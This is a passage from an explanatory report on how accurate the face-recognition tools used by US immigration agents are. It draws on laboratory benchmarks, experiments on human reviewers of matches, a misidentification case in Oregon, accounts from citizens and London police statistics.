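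The mix of people the police search for can affect which groups are wrongly matched more than bias in the software does. With equal numbers of probes from each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37 per cent of the people Cognitec's software wrongly ranked first. When the laboratory reweighted the probes to match arrest figures, their share fell to 9 per cent and white men became the largest group. In a search after a crime, the person wrongly matched from the gallery may become a suspect, while in a street check much of the risk falls on the person in front of the officer.

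British police have sometimes objected to a stricter setting or a better product. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the one known to be biased. The database holds more than 19 million custody photos, about a hundred times as many as the test gallery. Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has since reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The high error rates are therefore for a version in real use, but not for Cognitec's current one.

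NEC's record in Britain is better. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested its NeoFace software for live cameras, stored images and officers' phones. The police's own summary, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), reported no demographic variation in the phone searches. For live cameras, Computer Weekly reports a false match rate of one in 6,000 people when faces were compared against 10,000 photos at a threshold of 0.6, and no significant difference between demographic groups.

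That live setting would be useless for a huge gallery. One error in 6,000 searches of 10,000 photos is about one in 60 million comparisons. At that rate, searching 200 million photos for someone who is not in the gallery would produce more than three false matches on average, if the comparisons were independent. Nothing suggests that CBP uses this version or this threshold. The example only shows why it would need a different threshold.

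Evidence on region of birth comes mainly from a 2019 NIST study. For one part, NIST built a gallery of 800,000 Black and 800,000 white men aged 21 to 40, so that neither group had more possible look-alikes. In one-to-one comparisons, the study found the most false positives among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and the fewest among Eastern Europeans, often with very large gaps. Some algorithms from China did not have the problem with East Asian faces, which suggests that training photos are a cause. Several of the most accurate one-to-many algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives. IDEMIA Public Security now advertises a "top tier" result on that measure, so the gaps in the best products are probably still small, but buyers cannot assume this of every product.

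The British laboratory used the ethnicity that volunteers gave, and NIST used race or country of birth from official records, so neither measured skin colour directly in these tests. The British categories did not include one for Latin Americans, who make up most of the people ICE arrests, and only 24 of the 401 volunteers counted as "mixed and other". These results therefore provide little evidence of how often the software would confuse two men from Guatemala, for example.

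### Two illustrations of a small error rate

The following two calculations use invented settings. DHS has not published Mobile Fortify's threshold or error rate, so the calculations do not estimate how often the app is wrong.

**Illustration 1: errors per comparison.** Suppose that two photos of different people score above the threshold once in a billion comparisons, and that a search makes 200 million independent comparisons. The expected number of false matches for a person who is not in the gallery is

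200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.2

If a system wrongly matches one pair of faces in a billion and compares a person who is not in the database with 200 million faces, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^200,000,000, or about 18 per cent. The average is 0.2 false matches per search, but the chance is slightly below 20 per cent because some searches would return two or more.

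**Illustration 2: errors per search.** Suppose instead that the false positive rate is 0.3 per cent for a whole search, as in NIST's test. If officers scan 100,000 people who are not in the gallery, the software returns a wrong name for

100,000 × 0.003 = 300 people

The size of the gallery is not in this sum because the rate already includes it. A press release that quotes an error rate without saying whether it is per comparison or per search could mislead readers by a factor of millions.

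Some of the people checked in the 100,000 uses of ICE's app reported by February 2026 were in the gallery, but nobody outside the government knows how many. An estimate that about 300 people received wrong names would therefore be unsound even if the threshold were known.

How far an officer can trust a match also depends on the share of scanned people who are not in the gallery. At the same 0.3 per cent error rate, if half of 1,000 scanned people are in the gallery and the software finds nearly all of them, it returns about 500 right names and one or two wrong ones. If the gallery is a short hotlist with only one of the 1,000 people on it, the software returns one right name and about three wrong ones, so most matches are false even though the error rate is the same. DHS's description of the "Fortify the Border Hotlist" is unclear, so it is uncertain how far an officer can trust a match.

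### Speed and the order of comparisons

An officer on the street wants an answer within seconds, and NIST's benchmark measures speed as well as accuracy. The simplest search compares the probe's template with every template in the gallery. If each template has 512 numbers, searching 200 million photos takes about 100 billion multiplications. A modern server can handle that, but the computing load grows when many officers search at once.

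Face-matching software often searches in two stages to save time. It first makes a rough comparison and discards most of the gallery, then compares the remaining photos carefully. Each stage has its own cut-off. A stricter first cut-off makes the search faster but may discard the right photo, and lowering the second cut-off cannot bring it back.

The final threshold then sets the balance between false positives and false negatives. For a given algorithm, an operator can reduce both by supplying better photos or accepting a slower search. A shortcut can also reduce false positives by discarding some look-alikes, but it may discard the right person while a stranger passes the final stage. This is one reason why a company's fastest product may not be its most accurate, and why a test should use the settings that officers actually have.

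### Tests of document checks

Software that judges identity cards can accept a forgery or reject a genuine card. DHS's Science and Technology Directorate, the department's research arm, has tested such software for remote use, where somebody photographs a card at home to open an account or apply for a benefit. Its demonstration, which began in 2023, divided the task into three separate problems: deciding whether a document was genuine, matching a selfie to the photo on it, and detecting whether the selfie came from a live person.

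Testing face matching and document checks separately is useful because success at one can hide failure at the other. Only the face comparison can expose a thief with a stolen licence, but it can match a forger to their own photo on a false card, which only the document check can catch. An officer who sees a single "verified" result cannot tell which of the checks worked.

Rejections need particular care because most people carry genuine documents. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cards are forged, and that a program accepts 5 per cent of forgeries and rejects 5 per cent of genuine cards. It would reject nine or ten forgeries and about 50 genuine cards, so roughly five out of six people with a rejected card would have done nothing wrong. A bank can ask a customer to take another picture, but an officer on the street may already suspect the person, and the rejection seems to confirm that suspicion.

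Results from remote tests would apply only partly to a street stop. An officer who holds the card can examine features that a picture does not capture, but may have worse light and less patience than a customer at home. A test on American driving licences would also reveal little about how the software handles a Honduran consular card, because it needs genuine examples of each design for comparison.

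### From the laboratory to a phone photo on the street

The laboratory images closest to a street scan are 1,135 phone pictures from the British tests. Photographers took them indoors and outdoors with an ordinary Samsung smartphone, without controlling the light or background. Subjects could wear sunglasses and hats. Cognitec ranked the right person first for all but two of the pictures, and Idemia did so for every one. With a threshold between 2,751 and 3,981, Idemia also returned no false matches. These results show that faces in phone pictures can be matched accurately.

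The volunteers in the tests faced the camera and wanted a usable picture. If a photo was blurred or the person's eyes were closed, the photographer set it aside and took another. Every picture in the set had about 200 pixels between the eyes. An ICE officer can also retake a photo, but may accept the first result. The tests do not show how the software handles the pictures that the photographers set aside.

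The volunteers' reference pictures also came from the same project as the probes, so nobody had aged ten years, grown a beard or lost a lot of weight between the two photos. A government gallery, by contrast, may hold only a childhood visa photo of a man who is now 25. NIST's tests of old photos cover some of this problem, but matching two photos of an adult taken years apart is easier than matching an adult to a childhood photo.

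Good laboratory tests can still support useful conclusions. If an algorithm fails with clear photos and a small gallery, an agency should not expect it to work better in a dark car park with a gallery a thousand times larger. The tests can also rule out the claim that face recognition is inherently too inaccurate for any street check, since the leading products can recognise a cooperative person from a phone picture. They can't establish the probability that a particular match is right, because that depends on the threshold CBP chose, the photo the officer took, whether the person was in the gallery, and whether the officer notices a mistake.

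## Experiments on people who check the machine's matches

DHS calls Mobile Fortify's results "possible matches", which leaves the officer to decide whether a match is right. ICE similarly says that officers review ELITE's leads before acting. Psychologists have tested how well people check matches by showing them pairs of faces and counting the errors they catch. Untrained people catch most false positives. They do worst on the errors that remain when the software's threshold for a match is strict, and many abandon a correct answer when they learn that the software disagrees.

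### What 801 reviewers caught

In 2026, Edakoth and colleagues published the most relevant test, which DHS's research arm funded. They collected false positives from four commercial algorithms and asked 801 volunteers to judge them.

The researchers first ran each algorithm on passport-style photos of about 2,100 people. They found the thresholds at which it would match one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of strangers. From each of the three bands of scores between these thresholds, they took the three highest-scoring pairs of strangers, leaving out twins. They then added three pairs of photos that showed the same person.

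Each volunteer judged the twelve pairs from one algorithm on an iPad, with no training and no time limit. The volunteers did not know what the software had decided. They answered on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the photos showed different people to absolutely certain that they showed the same person. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as catching the error, which is generous, because an unsure officer might still make the arrest.

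| Security setting | Strangers the software would match | False positives caught | False positives missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 91.5% | 8.5% |
| Medium | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 90% | about 10% |
| Higher | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 79% | 21% |

The medium figures are calculated from the study's other statistics. At the highest setting, the share of errors that reviewers missed more than doubled, while the share they caught fell by about an eighth. One passage in the paper describes detection as falling by more than half, which must be a mistake.

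The choice of algorithm also mattered. At the highest setting, reviewers missed about 17 per cent of the false positives from two of the algorithms, but about 24 and 29 per cent of those from the other two. All four were similarly accurate on their own, so an agency that compared only their error rates would not have noticed the difference.

The volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches. If officers did the same with 500 true matches and two false ones, they would reject about 165 true matches to catch one or two errors. Real officers would probably reject fewer, because the researchers had picked the lowest-scoring true pairs they could find above the strictest threshold. Nine of the twelve pairs also showed two different people, which may have made the volunteers more suspicious than an officer whose app is usually right.

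### Why a strict threshold leaves harder errors

A strict threshold first removes the errors that people can easily catch. A lax threshold may match two strangers with different noses and jawlines, but a reviewer will usually notice the difference. Strangers get past a strict threshold only if they look very alike, and they tend to look alike to people too. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, had predicted that such errors would be rare but much harder for people to detect. They said that false negatives, by contrast, often have a visible cause, such as a face mask or an injury.

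The volunteers might simply have become readier to answer "same". To check this, Edakoth and colleagues calculated their sensitivity, a measure of how well they could tell the two kinds of pair apart:

d′ = z(share of true matches accepted) − z(share of false positives accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, and a d′ of zero means guessing. At the lower setting, the shares were 67 and 8.5 per cent, which gives a d′ of 0.44 + 1.37 = 1.81. At the higher setting, d′ was 1.24. The volunteers had become somewhat more willing to say "same", but also worse at telling the difference.

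A strict threshold still lets far fewer false positives through overall. If the software compares a million pairs of strangers, a threshold that allows one false positive per 1,000 comparisons produces 1,000 of them, and reviewers with the error rates in the table would miss about 90. A threshold of one in 100,000 produces ten, and reviewers would miss two or three. But reviewers are more than twice as likely to miss each false positive at the stricter threshold, so human review gives less protection to the people whom the software still wrongly matches.

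A street search of 200 million photos would probably need an even stricter threshold than any in this experiment, since one false match per million pairs would still return about 200 strangers. Edakoth and colleagues expect reviewers to do worse at thresholds stricter than that, but their photo collection was too small to provide enough pairs to test this.

### The most similar stranger in a large gallery

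After a crime, police sometimes use a security camera picture to search a gallery of photos, then put the top result in a photo lineup for a witness. If the culprit is not in the gallery, the witness sees the stranger in it who looks most like the culprit. In July 2026, Argueta and colleagues measured how often people pick that stranger.

The study used police photos of adult Black men, the group with the most usable pictures in the collection. For each of eight "suspects", software found the most similar stranger in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images. The researchers put that stranger in a lineup with five other men from further down the software's ranking.

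The 104 student participants each did six lineups. They first learned a suspect's face by sorting eight photos by whether they showed him. After a minute's break, they looked at the lineup one photo at a time and said whether each showed the man they remembered.

Participants picked the look-alike in 8.2 per cent of lineups with the 500-image gallery, 8.7 per cent with 5,000 images and 20.2 per cent with 24,000. They correctly said the suspect was absent in about 60, 57 and 38 per cent of lineups, respectively. They picked the look-alike only slightly more often than each of the other five men on average with the smallest gallery, but more than twice as often with the largest.

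People who picked someone were also slightly more confident with the largest gallery than with the middle one (6.2 against 5.4 out of 10). This combination is unfortunate because a court may take a witness's confidence as a sign of accuracy.

The result for the largest gallery comes from 104 lineups and only six suspects, so one or two very close look-alikes could have raised the error rate considerably. Errors also hardly changed when the gallery grew from 500 to 5,000, which makes it risky to extend the trend to a gallery of 200 million. The explanation is still sound, because the software's similarity score between the suspect and the closest stranger rose from 0.18 to 0.25 and then to 0.41 as the galleries grew. In one way, an officer with a phone has an easier task than these students, who had to remember the face.

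### Passport officers and face examiners

Experience does little to improve accuracy. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photos with people standing in front of them. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a street check. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photos that showed somebody else. In a further test, they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to their training or how long they had done the job.

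A year later, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists of candidates that software had picked from a large passport database. Participants got more than half of the searches for adults wrong, and more than 60 per cent of those for children. Again, passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist face examiners did better, getting roughly 70 per cent right, according to Argueta and colleagues.

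The software in that test predates modern neural networks, but better software does not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. Argueta and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Clothier and others in which newer algorithms produced lists containing strangers who looked more like the person being sought. Examiners made more mistakes with these lists, whether or not the right person was on them.

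Choosing reviewers for their skill at recognising faces looks more promising than relying on experience. In *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, Ramon and Vowels (2026) studied 270 Berlin police officers, 68 of whom met laboratory criteria for "super-recognizers", people who are exceptionally good at it. As a group, these 68 did better than the other officers on all five parts of a test made from real police material. The criteria were less reliable for picking out individual officers, and the study did not test how super-recognizers perform when software gives them an answer.

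### Knowing the machine's answer

Edakoth and colleagues hid the software's decision from their reviewers, but an officer looks at a match because the software has reported one. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers compared pairs of faces, some labelled "same person" or "different people". The label moved their answers by one step on a seven-point scale, whether they believed it came from a computer or a human. It changed how much likeness they required before they said "same", but did not make them worse at telling faces apart.

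Asking people to decide first does not fully solve the problem. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated system, and answered again. They knew that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 65 to 79 per cent, but they would have done better by accepting all of them.

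The researchers deliberately reversed the system's answers on six pairs, making them wrong. Seeing these wrong answers cut participants' accuracy on those pairs by between 31 and 45 per cent, depending on the viewing time. People who had been guessing gave up a correct answer about a third of the time, and those who had been "definitely" sure did so 7 per cent of the time. The faces had disappeared by then, so participants could not look again, whereas an officer could.

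Letting people choose when to see the software's advice did not help either. In the first experiment in Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, 80 participants asked for the software's answer on about a quarter of the pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw it, and wrong answers from the software made them less accurate in both cases.

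People's beliefs about the software's accuracy also affect how much they rely on it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, told 94 participants that the software's accuracy was 95 per cent, 70 per cent or unknown. The actual figure was always about 93 per cent. Participants relied on the software less when they believed the figure was 70 per cent. This made them somewhat less accurate when the software was right, but its errors misled them less. If ICE tells its officers that a match is "definitive", as Representative Thompson's account suggests, they would probably catch fewer errors.

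Other information on the screen can also influence a reviewer. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 people a photo of a robber and three candidate matches, all presumably innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned one candidate a record of similar crimes, another an alibi and the third a military career. Among participants who picked someone, 51 per cent chose the man with the criminal record, compared with the 33 per cent expected from an even split.

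In the other task, the candidates had randomly assigned confidence scores. Participants thought the man with the highest score looked most like the robber, but they did not pick him more often. The two tasks are not perfectly comparable, because one used only Black faces and the other only white ones, and most participants were white.

In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) gave 180 untrained people a copy of the system that Italian police use, with 50 candidates per search. When the right person was not among the candidates, participants picked a stranger in 28 per cent of searches if they saw eight faces at a time, and in about 40 per cent if they saw four or one. Similarity percentages again made little difference, with no significant overall effect on accuracy.

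For Mobile Fortify, the personal file is therefore a bigger concern than a score would be. An officer who sees a deportation order next to a name may judge the two faces to be more alike than they are. Stewart and Kukucka recommend that reviewers record a decision about the faces before seeing such information. An app could easily enforce this order.

### From the test room to a street stop

No public figure exists for the share of Mobile Fortify's false positives that officers catch. The experiments can only suggest whether that share is likely to be higher or lower than the 79 per cent caught at the strictest setting Edakoth and colleagues tested.

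The photos in these experiments were all sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front. A photo taken on the street may be dark, and the stored one may be ten years old, so officers would probably miss more errors than the participants did. Argueta and colleagues describe a study of Australian government examiners that found more false alarms with longer candidate lists, so showing a single candidate should help. But a single candidate drawn from a huge gallery is also likely to be an unusually close look-alike. Not displaying a score probably makes little difference.

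Time pressure makes errors more likely, though perhaps by less than one might expect. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, people working without help were about 68 per cent accurate when they had ten seconds to look and 63 per cent when they had two. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) found that performance worsened when people had to average four seconds or less per pair. Their participants also became more likely to answer "match" as the session went on, which is worrying for an officer who scans people throughout a shift.

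A long run of correct matches may lead people to rely too much on the software. In another experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, which Kokje and colleagues describe, participants first completed a round in which the software was always right and they received feedback on their own performance. They then relied on the software more and made more errors when it was wrong.

The officer's main advantage is that they can examine and question the real person. A second scan can also help, because if it returns a different name, at least one of the matches must be wrong. This happened when Mobile Fortify gave two different wrong names for a detained woman. These checks should reduce errors if officers carry them out, but the passport officers' 14 per cent error rate shows that seeing the person's face live is not enough by itself.

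An officer who has already decided to hold someone in handcuffs is probably less willing to reject the match, since that may mean admitting a mistake in front of colleagues. The handcuffed person also can't reach for a wallet or phone to prove who they are, and the handcuffs alone may make them look guilty. Reviewers in these experiments had no personal stake in the answer, so the size of this effect is unknown.

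These findings apply only when the officer can compare two faces. ICE's text-message app doesn't show local police a stored photo, so ICE has to make any comparison.

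## Errors and uses reported from the field

The most detailed public account of a Mobile Fortify misidentification comes from an officer who used a phone to scan a handcuffed woman in Woodburn, Oregon, on 30 October 2025 and later described the searches under oath. The woman was looking at the ground, whereas the reviewers in the laboratory experiments had two clear photos to compare.

### Two searches, two names

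The woman, identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-, was in the van that officers had followed from the Woodburn apartment complex. According to WIRED's account of the testimony, an officer moved her to photograph her face, and she cried out in pain. The first search returned a woman named Maria, a match the officer rated "a maybe". Officers called out "Maria" to see whether she would react. She didn't, so the officer took another photo, and the second search returned a different person. The officer said that match was "possible" but added, "I don't know."

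404 Media reported that both names the software gave for her were wrong. It is unclear whether DHS had a photo of her. If it did not, both searches should have returned no match, and a higher match threshold might have prevented the errors. If it did, the software also missed the right record twice, and a better picture might have helped more than a higher threshold.

The officer in Woodburn testified that the app did not show how confident it was in a match, so the only check was to compare the eyes, nose and mouth visually. A confidence score would have been of limited help, because it is not the probability that the match is correct. A list of other candidates might have helped more. Such a list can show that the software found somebody else just as similar, a technical expert explains in a sworn statement published by NACDL (2019), the American association of criminal defence lawyers.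 The officer learned this only by taking a second photo.

Judge Mustafa Kasubhai concluded that only fingerprinting could have made the officers certain, according to Biometric Update. DHS's procedure calls for fingerprints when the face search returns no result, but in this case it had returned a result twice.

When asked about probable cause, the officer said that the woman spoke Spanish, that she was with people who appeared to be noncitizens, and that the app had returned a possible match. Many American citizens speak Spanish and travel to work with immigrants. The match was the only ground specific to her, and the officer doubted it. The officers had handcuffed her before the first search, so the match can't have been their reason for doing so. Another agent in the case testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, a target that gives agents little reason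 to drop a doubtful match.

ICE moved her to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, the same day. Her lawyers went to court immediately, and ICE had released her by 3 November, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Kasubhai's preliminary ruling against ICE concerns warrantless arrests made without first assessing whether the person was likely to escape. He did not rule that face recognition was unlawful. Inside Class Actions' *Class Certification Granted in ICE Warrantless Arrest Lawsuit* (2026) reports that on 24 June he let the case proceed on behalf of everyone in Oregon whom ICE has arrested, or may arrest, in this way. His injunction also orders the government to report every 30 days on its warrantless arrests in Oregon and to document the circumstances. Those reports ought to mention any face match that officers relied on.

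Little about the case is recorded outside court. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1353* (2026) relies on a single news report and gives an approximate date of 15 October, about two weeks before the arrest. The error is small, but researchers who count AI failures often start from such databases, which can list only failures that someone has made public.

### The claim that a match is "definitive"

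The officer's "maybe" seems inconsistent with Representative Bennie Thompson's report that ICE officials consider a match "definitive". According to Thompson, whose account 404 Media published in October 2025, an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, "if the app says the person is an alien".

Every public version of the claim seems to go back to Congressman Thompson's account of a conversation, but his name drops out as others repeat it, so a reader could easily mistake the repetitions for separate confirmations. Davis Vanguard's *Face Recognition and the ‘Trump Terror’* (2025), an opinion piece, attributes the claim to Thompson and adds "If true". By January, 404 Media was writing that ICE "has told lawmakers" that the app should be trusted over a birth certificate. In February, Just Futures Law wrote that ICE officials "have stated" that they consider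 a match definitive.

Thompson's account still deserves weight because his committee oversees DHS, he quoted a specific word, and officials who were in the conversation could have contradicted him. But he was not a neutral witness, having called ICE's use of the app "frightening, repugnant, and unconstitutional". A written instruction to officers or a transcript of the briefing would settle the matter, but neither is public.

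DHS has not clearly confirmed or withdrawn the claim. In October 2025 it said it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE Is Using New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, although CBP confirmed that agents were using the app. In its January 2026 inventory, DHS wrote of "possible matches", nearly the opposite of "definitive". In early 2026 it also told news outlets that the app has a "deliberately high matching threshold".

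The app matched one woman in Oregon to two different strangers, which is hard to explain if the match threshold is high, but it could happen. A threshold that is high for an airport gallery may be too low for 200 million photos. The app might also show officers candidates that score below the threshold, or the woman might resemble an unusual number of people. DHS could narrow down the explanation by publishing the threshold and the scores of the two matches.

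The Oregon testimony is also some evidence of how officers treat a match in practice. The officer did not regard the first result as definitive and looked for a way to test it. But the officer worked for CBP, and Thompson was describing instructions to ICE officers, so the testimony does not refute him.

### Citizens and observers

Several US citizens have described immigration agents scanning their faces or addressing them by name. The evidence ranges from sworn statements to secondhand summaries, and in some cases it is unclear whether the agent ran a face search.

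The strongest account from an observer comes from Richfield, a suburb of Minneapolis. In January 2026 a woman was following immigration agents in her car when one of them walked up and addressed her by name. She said in a sworn declaration, reported by Ars Technica, that he told her he had facial recognition and was recording her. Three days later, she learned that she had lost her membership of Global Entry, CBP's fast-track programme for trusted travellers, and TSA PreCheck, its domestic counterpart. *ICE Already Knew Her Name*, by McCray Jones, appears to describe the same encounter.

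Her declaration is good evidence of what the agent told her and what she lost, but weaker evidence that he had scanned her face, because she was in a car and he could have got her name from the licence plate. If he did scan her, the search worked. Global Entry members give CBP a photo, and Mobile Fortify apparently uses photos from such programmes. She suspects that she lost her membership in retaliation. The timing fits, but only CBP's records could confirm the reason. The harm she describes would come from a correct identification, so better face matching would not prevent it.

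In another Minnesota case, a young citizen of Somali descent alleges in a lawsuit that agents tackled him during his lunch break in Minneapolis in December 2025, refused to look at his identification, and repeatedly tried and failed to scan his face before driving him to a federal building. He says he was then able to show them a picture of his passport card, which settled the matter within minutes, and they released him. Bystanders filmed part of the arrest.

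Video can show an officer's conduct more reliably than memory, but it often leaves out the result of the check. 404 Media describes the footage, apparently from Chicago, of the two young men on bicycles. An officer asks a colleague, "can you do facial?" The colleague gets one of the men to turn towards the sun and holds a phone over his face for a couple of seconds. The officer then looks at the screen and asks him to verify his name. The video stops there, so viewers can't tell what name came up or whether it was right.

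Asking "What is your name?" is a better test of a match than asking "Are you Daniel?" If the match is wrong, the answer to the first question will probably differ from the name in the file, but a frightened teenager may agree or say nothing when asked the second. The officers in Oregon used the weaker form when they called out "Maria". The woman stayed silent, so they tried again, but if she had looked up at the noise, they might have taken that as confirmation.

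In the best-known video from Maine, from January 2026, an agent in Portland films an observer and her car, tells her he has a "nice little database", and says she is now considered a domestic terrorist. DHS denied keeping any such database. The observer and another observer later sued. The video does not show a face search. An agency could later search using the agent's recording of her face, but the video does not establish that anyone did. Observers have reason to care about being recorded even if no agent scanned them, because ICE's data on a person can reach CBP's border screening, as Kimery reports.

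Press reports suggest that there were other such encounters. The New York Times found that in January agents told at least seven US citizens in and around Minneapolis that they were being recorded with facial recognition. It relied on activists' accounts and on videos it had verified. NPR spoke to observers whom agents had approached by name. In all of these cases, the public learned of the scan because an agent announced it or because the person was watching for it. Someone who walks past an agent holding a phone has no way to know whether they have been scanned.

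Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, argue that face recognition played an "integral role" in the Minnesota operation, which the city of Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests. They also argue that Black migrants are at greater risk because agents scan them more often and the software is less accurate for them. More frequent scanning is plausible in Minneapolis, where many immigrants are Somali. The laboratory tests show that the difference in accuracy depends on the product and the threshold. DHS has not published the number of people scanned in Minnesota or a breakdown by ethnicity, so nobody outside the government can test either claim with field data.

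### More than 100,000 uses and no error rate

The figure of 100,000 uses comes from a complaint that Illinois and Chicago filed against DHS in January 2026. WIRED cited the figure in February, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project then summarised it as WIRED's finding. A complaint presents one side's case, so the number alone would deserve some caution. A later count of more than 200,000, attributed to Matthew Elliston of ICE, makes it more credible. An ICE official is better placed to know the total than a state suing the department, though his figure also reached the public secondhand.

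Neither count includes the outcomes. Dividing the two known errors in Oregon by 200,000 searches would not give a valid error rate, because nobody has checked the other 199,998. The Oregon errors also don't show that the app usually fails.

To calculate an error rate, someone must establish each person's identity without relying on the app. Each result can then be classified as the right name, another person's name, no match for someone in the gallery, no match for someone not in it, or a photo the software could not use. Only results that give another person's name are false positives.

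DHS could learn a lot about how often searches return wrong names by checking a modest random sample against fingerprints or documents. If it checked 1,000 searches and found no wrong names, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was no higher than about 0.3 per cent, or 600 wrong names in 200,000 searches. If it checked 10,000 and found none, the upper limit would fall to about 60 in 200,000.

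The sample would have to be random because some errors are much easier to find than others. ICE takes fingerprints from people it detains, so it can find out fairly easily when it has the wrong person. A check limited to detained people would miss everyone officers let go because the app wrongly matched them to a stranger with a clean record.

Case reports have the same problem. Reporters do not write about scans that correctly identify someone with a deportation order, which makes the app look worse than it is, but many wrong matches are never made public, which makes it look better. The Oregon case came to light because a judge ordered the officers to appear in person and answer questions. The government produced nine witnesses over two days in December 2025, which is far more scrutiny than a street scan normally gets.

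The Oregon case shows that Mobile Fortify can return a stranger's record, that it can do so twice in a row for the same person, and that an officer can cite such a result as grounds for an arrest. One case is enough to refute a claim that a match is always right. Determining whether such failures are common would take many more cases, collected regardless of outcome.

Criminal cases can expose errors more reliably, though often slowly. McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* that a Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false match. She alleges that police in North Dakota treated the match as probable cause without other evidence. Criminal defendants have a right to a lawyer, who can look for an alibi, but people in deportation proceedings have no right to one at public expense. Someone officers release after a ten-minute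 stop has no proceedings in which an error could be found.

### What London's police count

London's Metropolitan Police publishes the kind of figures that DHS does not. It uses live face recognition, in which a camera, usually on a van, films everyone who walks past. Officers prepare a watchlist beforehand, typically of people wanted for an offence or subject to court conditions. When the software matches a passing face to someone on the list, it alerts an officer, who compares the two faces and decides whether to stop the person.

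In its annual report for the year to September 2025, the force gave these totals:

| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned | about 3.1 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 |
| False alerts | 10 |
| False alerts for Black people | 8 |
| Arrests | 962 |

About one passer-by in 315,000 set off a false alert, and more than 99 per cent of alerts were correct. According to the force, officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. These results are very good, and they have a firmer basis than any public figure for Mobile Fortify because an officer was there to check each alert.

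The breakdown by ethnicity is less reassuring. Eight of the ten people who set off false alerts were Black, and chance alone is a poor explanation for this, even with so few alerts. If 40 per cent of the people who walked past the cameras were Black, roughly three times their share of London's population, and every passer-by was equally likely to set off a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be Black only about 1 per cent of the time. The software may be less accurate for Black faces at the threshold the police used, or the watchlists may contain more look-alikes for Black passers-by. The force could help to separate these explanations by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists alongside the alerts.

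London's low false-alert rate can't be applied to Mobile Fortify, mainly because the galleries differ so much in size. The London cameras were wrong for about one passer-by in 315,000. If the average watchlist held 15,000 photos, they made about 47 billion comparisons in the year, with one false alert for every 4.7 billion. At that rate, a search of a national gallery of 200 million photos for someone who is not among them would return a stranger about 4 per cent of the time, or once in 24 searches. This calculation is only illustrative, because it treats the comparisons as independent, and CBP uses different photos and may use a much stricter threshold.

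The two kinds of search also affect people differently. Watchlist cameras scan millions of people whom the police have no reason to suspect, and nearly all of them walk on without noticing. The police almost immediately delete the face templates of people who do not match. An officer with a phone scans far fewer people, but has already chosen each one. A search that finds no match does not necessarily end the stop, and CBP keeps the photo for 15 years. A correct watchlist match identifies someone the police listed for a stated reason, whereas most people in a government photo gallery are there because they travelled or applied for a visa.

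*Transparency and Policy Recommendations for Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argues for evaluating the two uses separately. That is right, because the figures from London's cameras don't show that a phone app in Oregon is accurate, and an error in Oregon doesn't show that London's cameras are inaccurate.

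London's count omits wanted people whom the software fails to recognise as they pass the camera, because no alert sounds and nobody records a miss. Field figures can therefore include false alerts but not false negatives, so the National Physical Laboratory added volunteers' faces to the list and then had the volunteers walk past the cameras. DHS could test Mobile Fortify in the same way, by having officers scan colleagues whose photos are in the gallery and others whose photos are not.

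A closer comparison for Mobile Fortify may be the phone app that South Wales Police and Gwent Police gave officers in December 2024. It searches custody photos when someone cannot or will not give their name. Its gallery is still far smaller than CBP's, but in both cases an officer uses a phone to scan someone on the street. Counts of the app's searches, with every result checked against the person's real identity, would be better evidence about street scans than more data from the vans in London.

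## Who can find and correct an error: audits, rules and lawsuits

Suppose Mobile Fortify matches a Texas-born man carrying no papers to someone else who has a deportation order. The officer now has the wrong name, CBP has stored a record of the scan, and ICE may soon open an arrest file. Different people control the officer's information, the record and the file, so correcting one does not necessarily correct the others. To ask for a correction, the man must also find out that the app was wrong, which is unlikely if the officer lets him go without mentioning a name.

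### The officer and the supervisor

The officer can correct an error fastest, by taking fingerprints, scanning again or accepting a document. DHS has published no rule that requires officers to do any of this after a match, and according to Representative Thompson, ICE lets officers ignore even a birth certificate.

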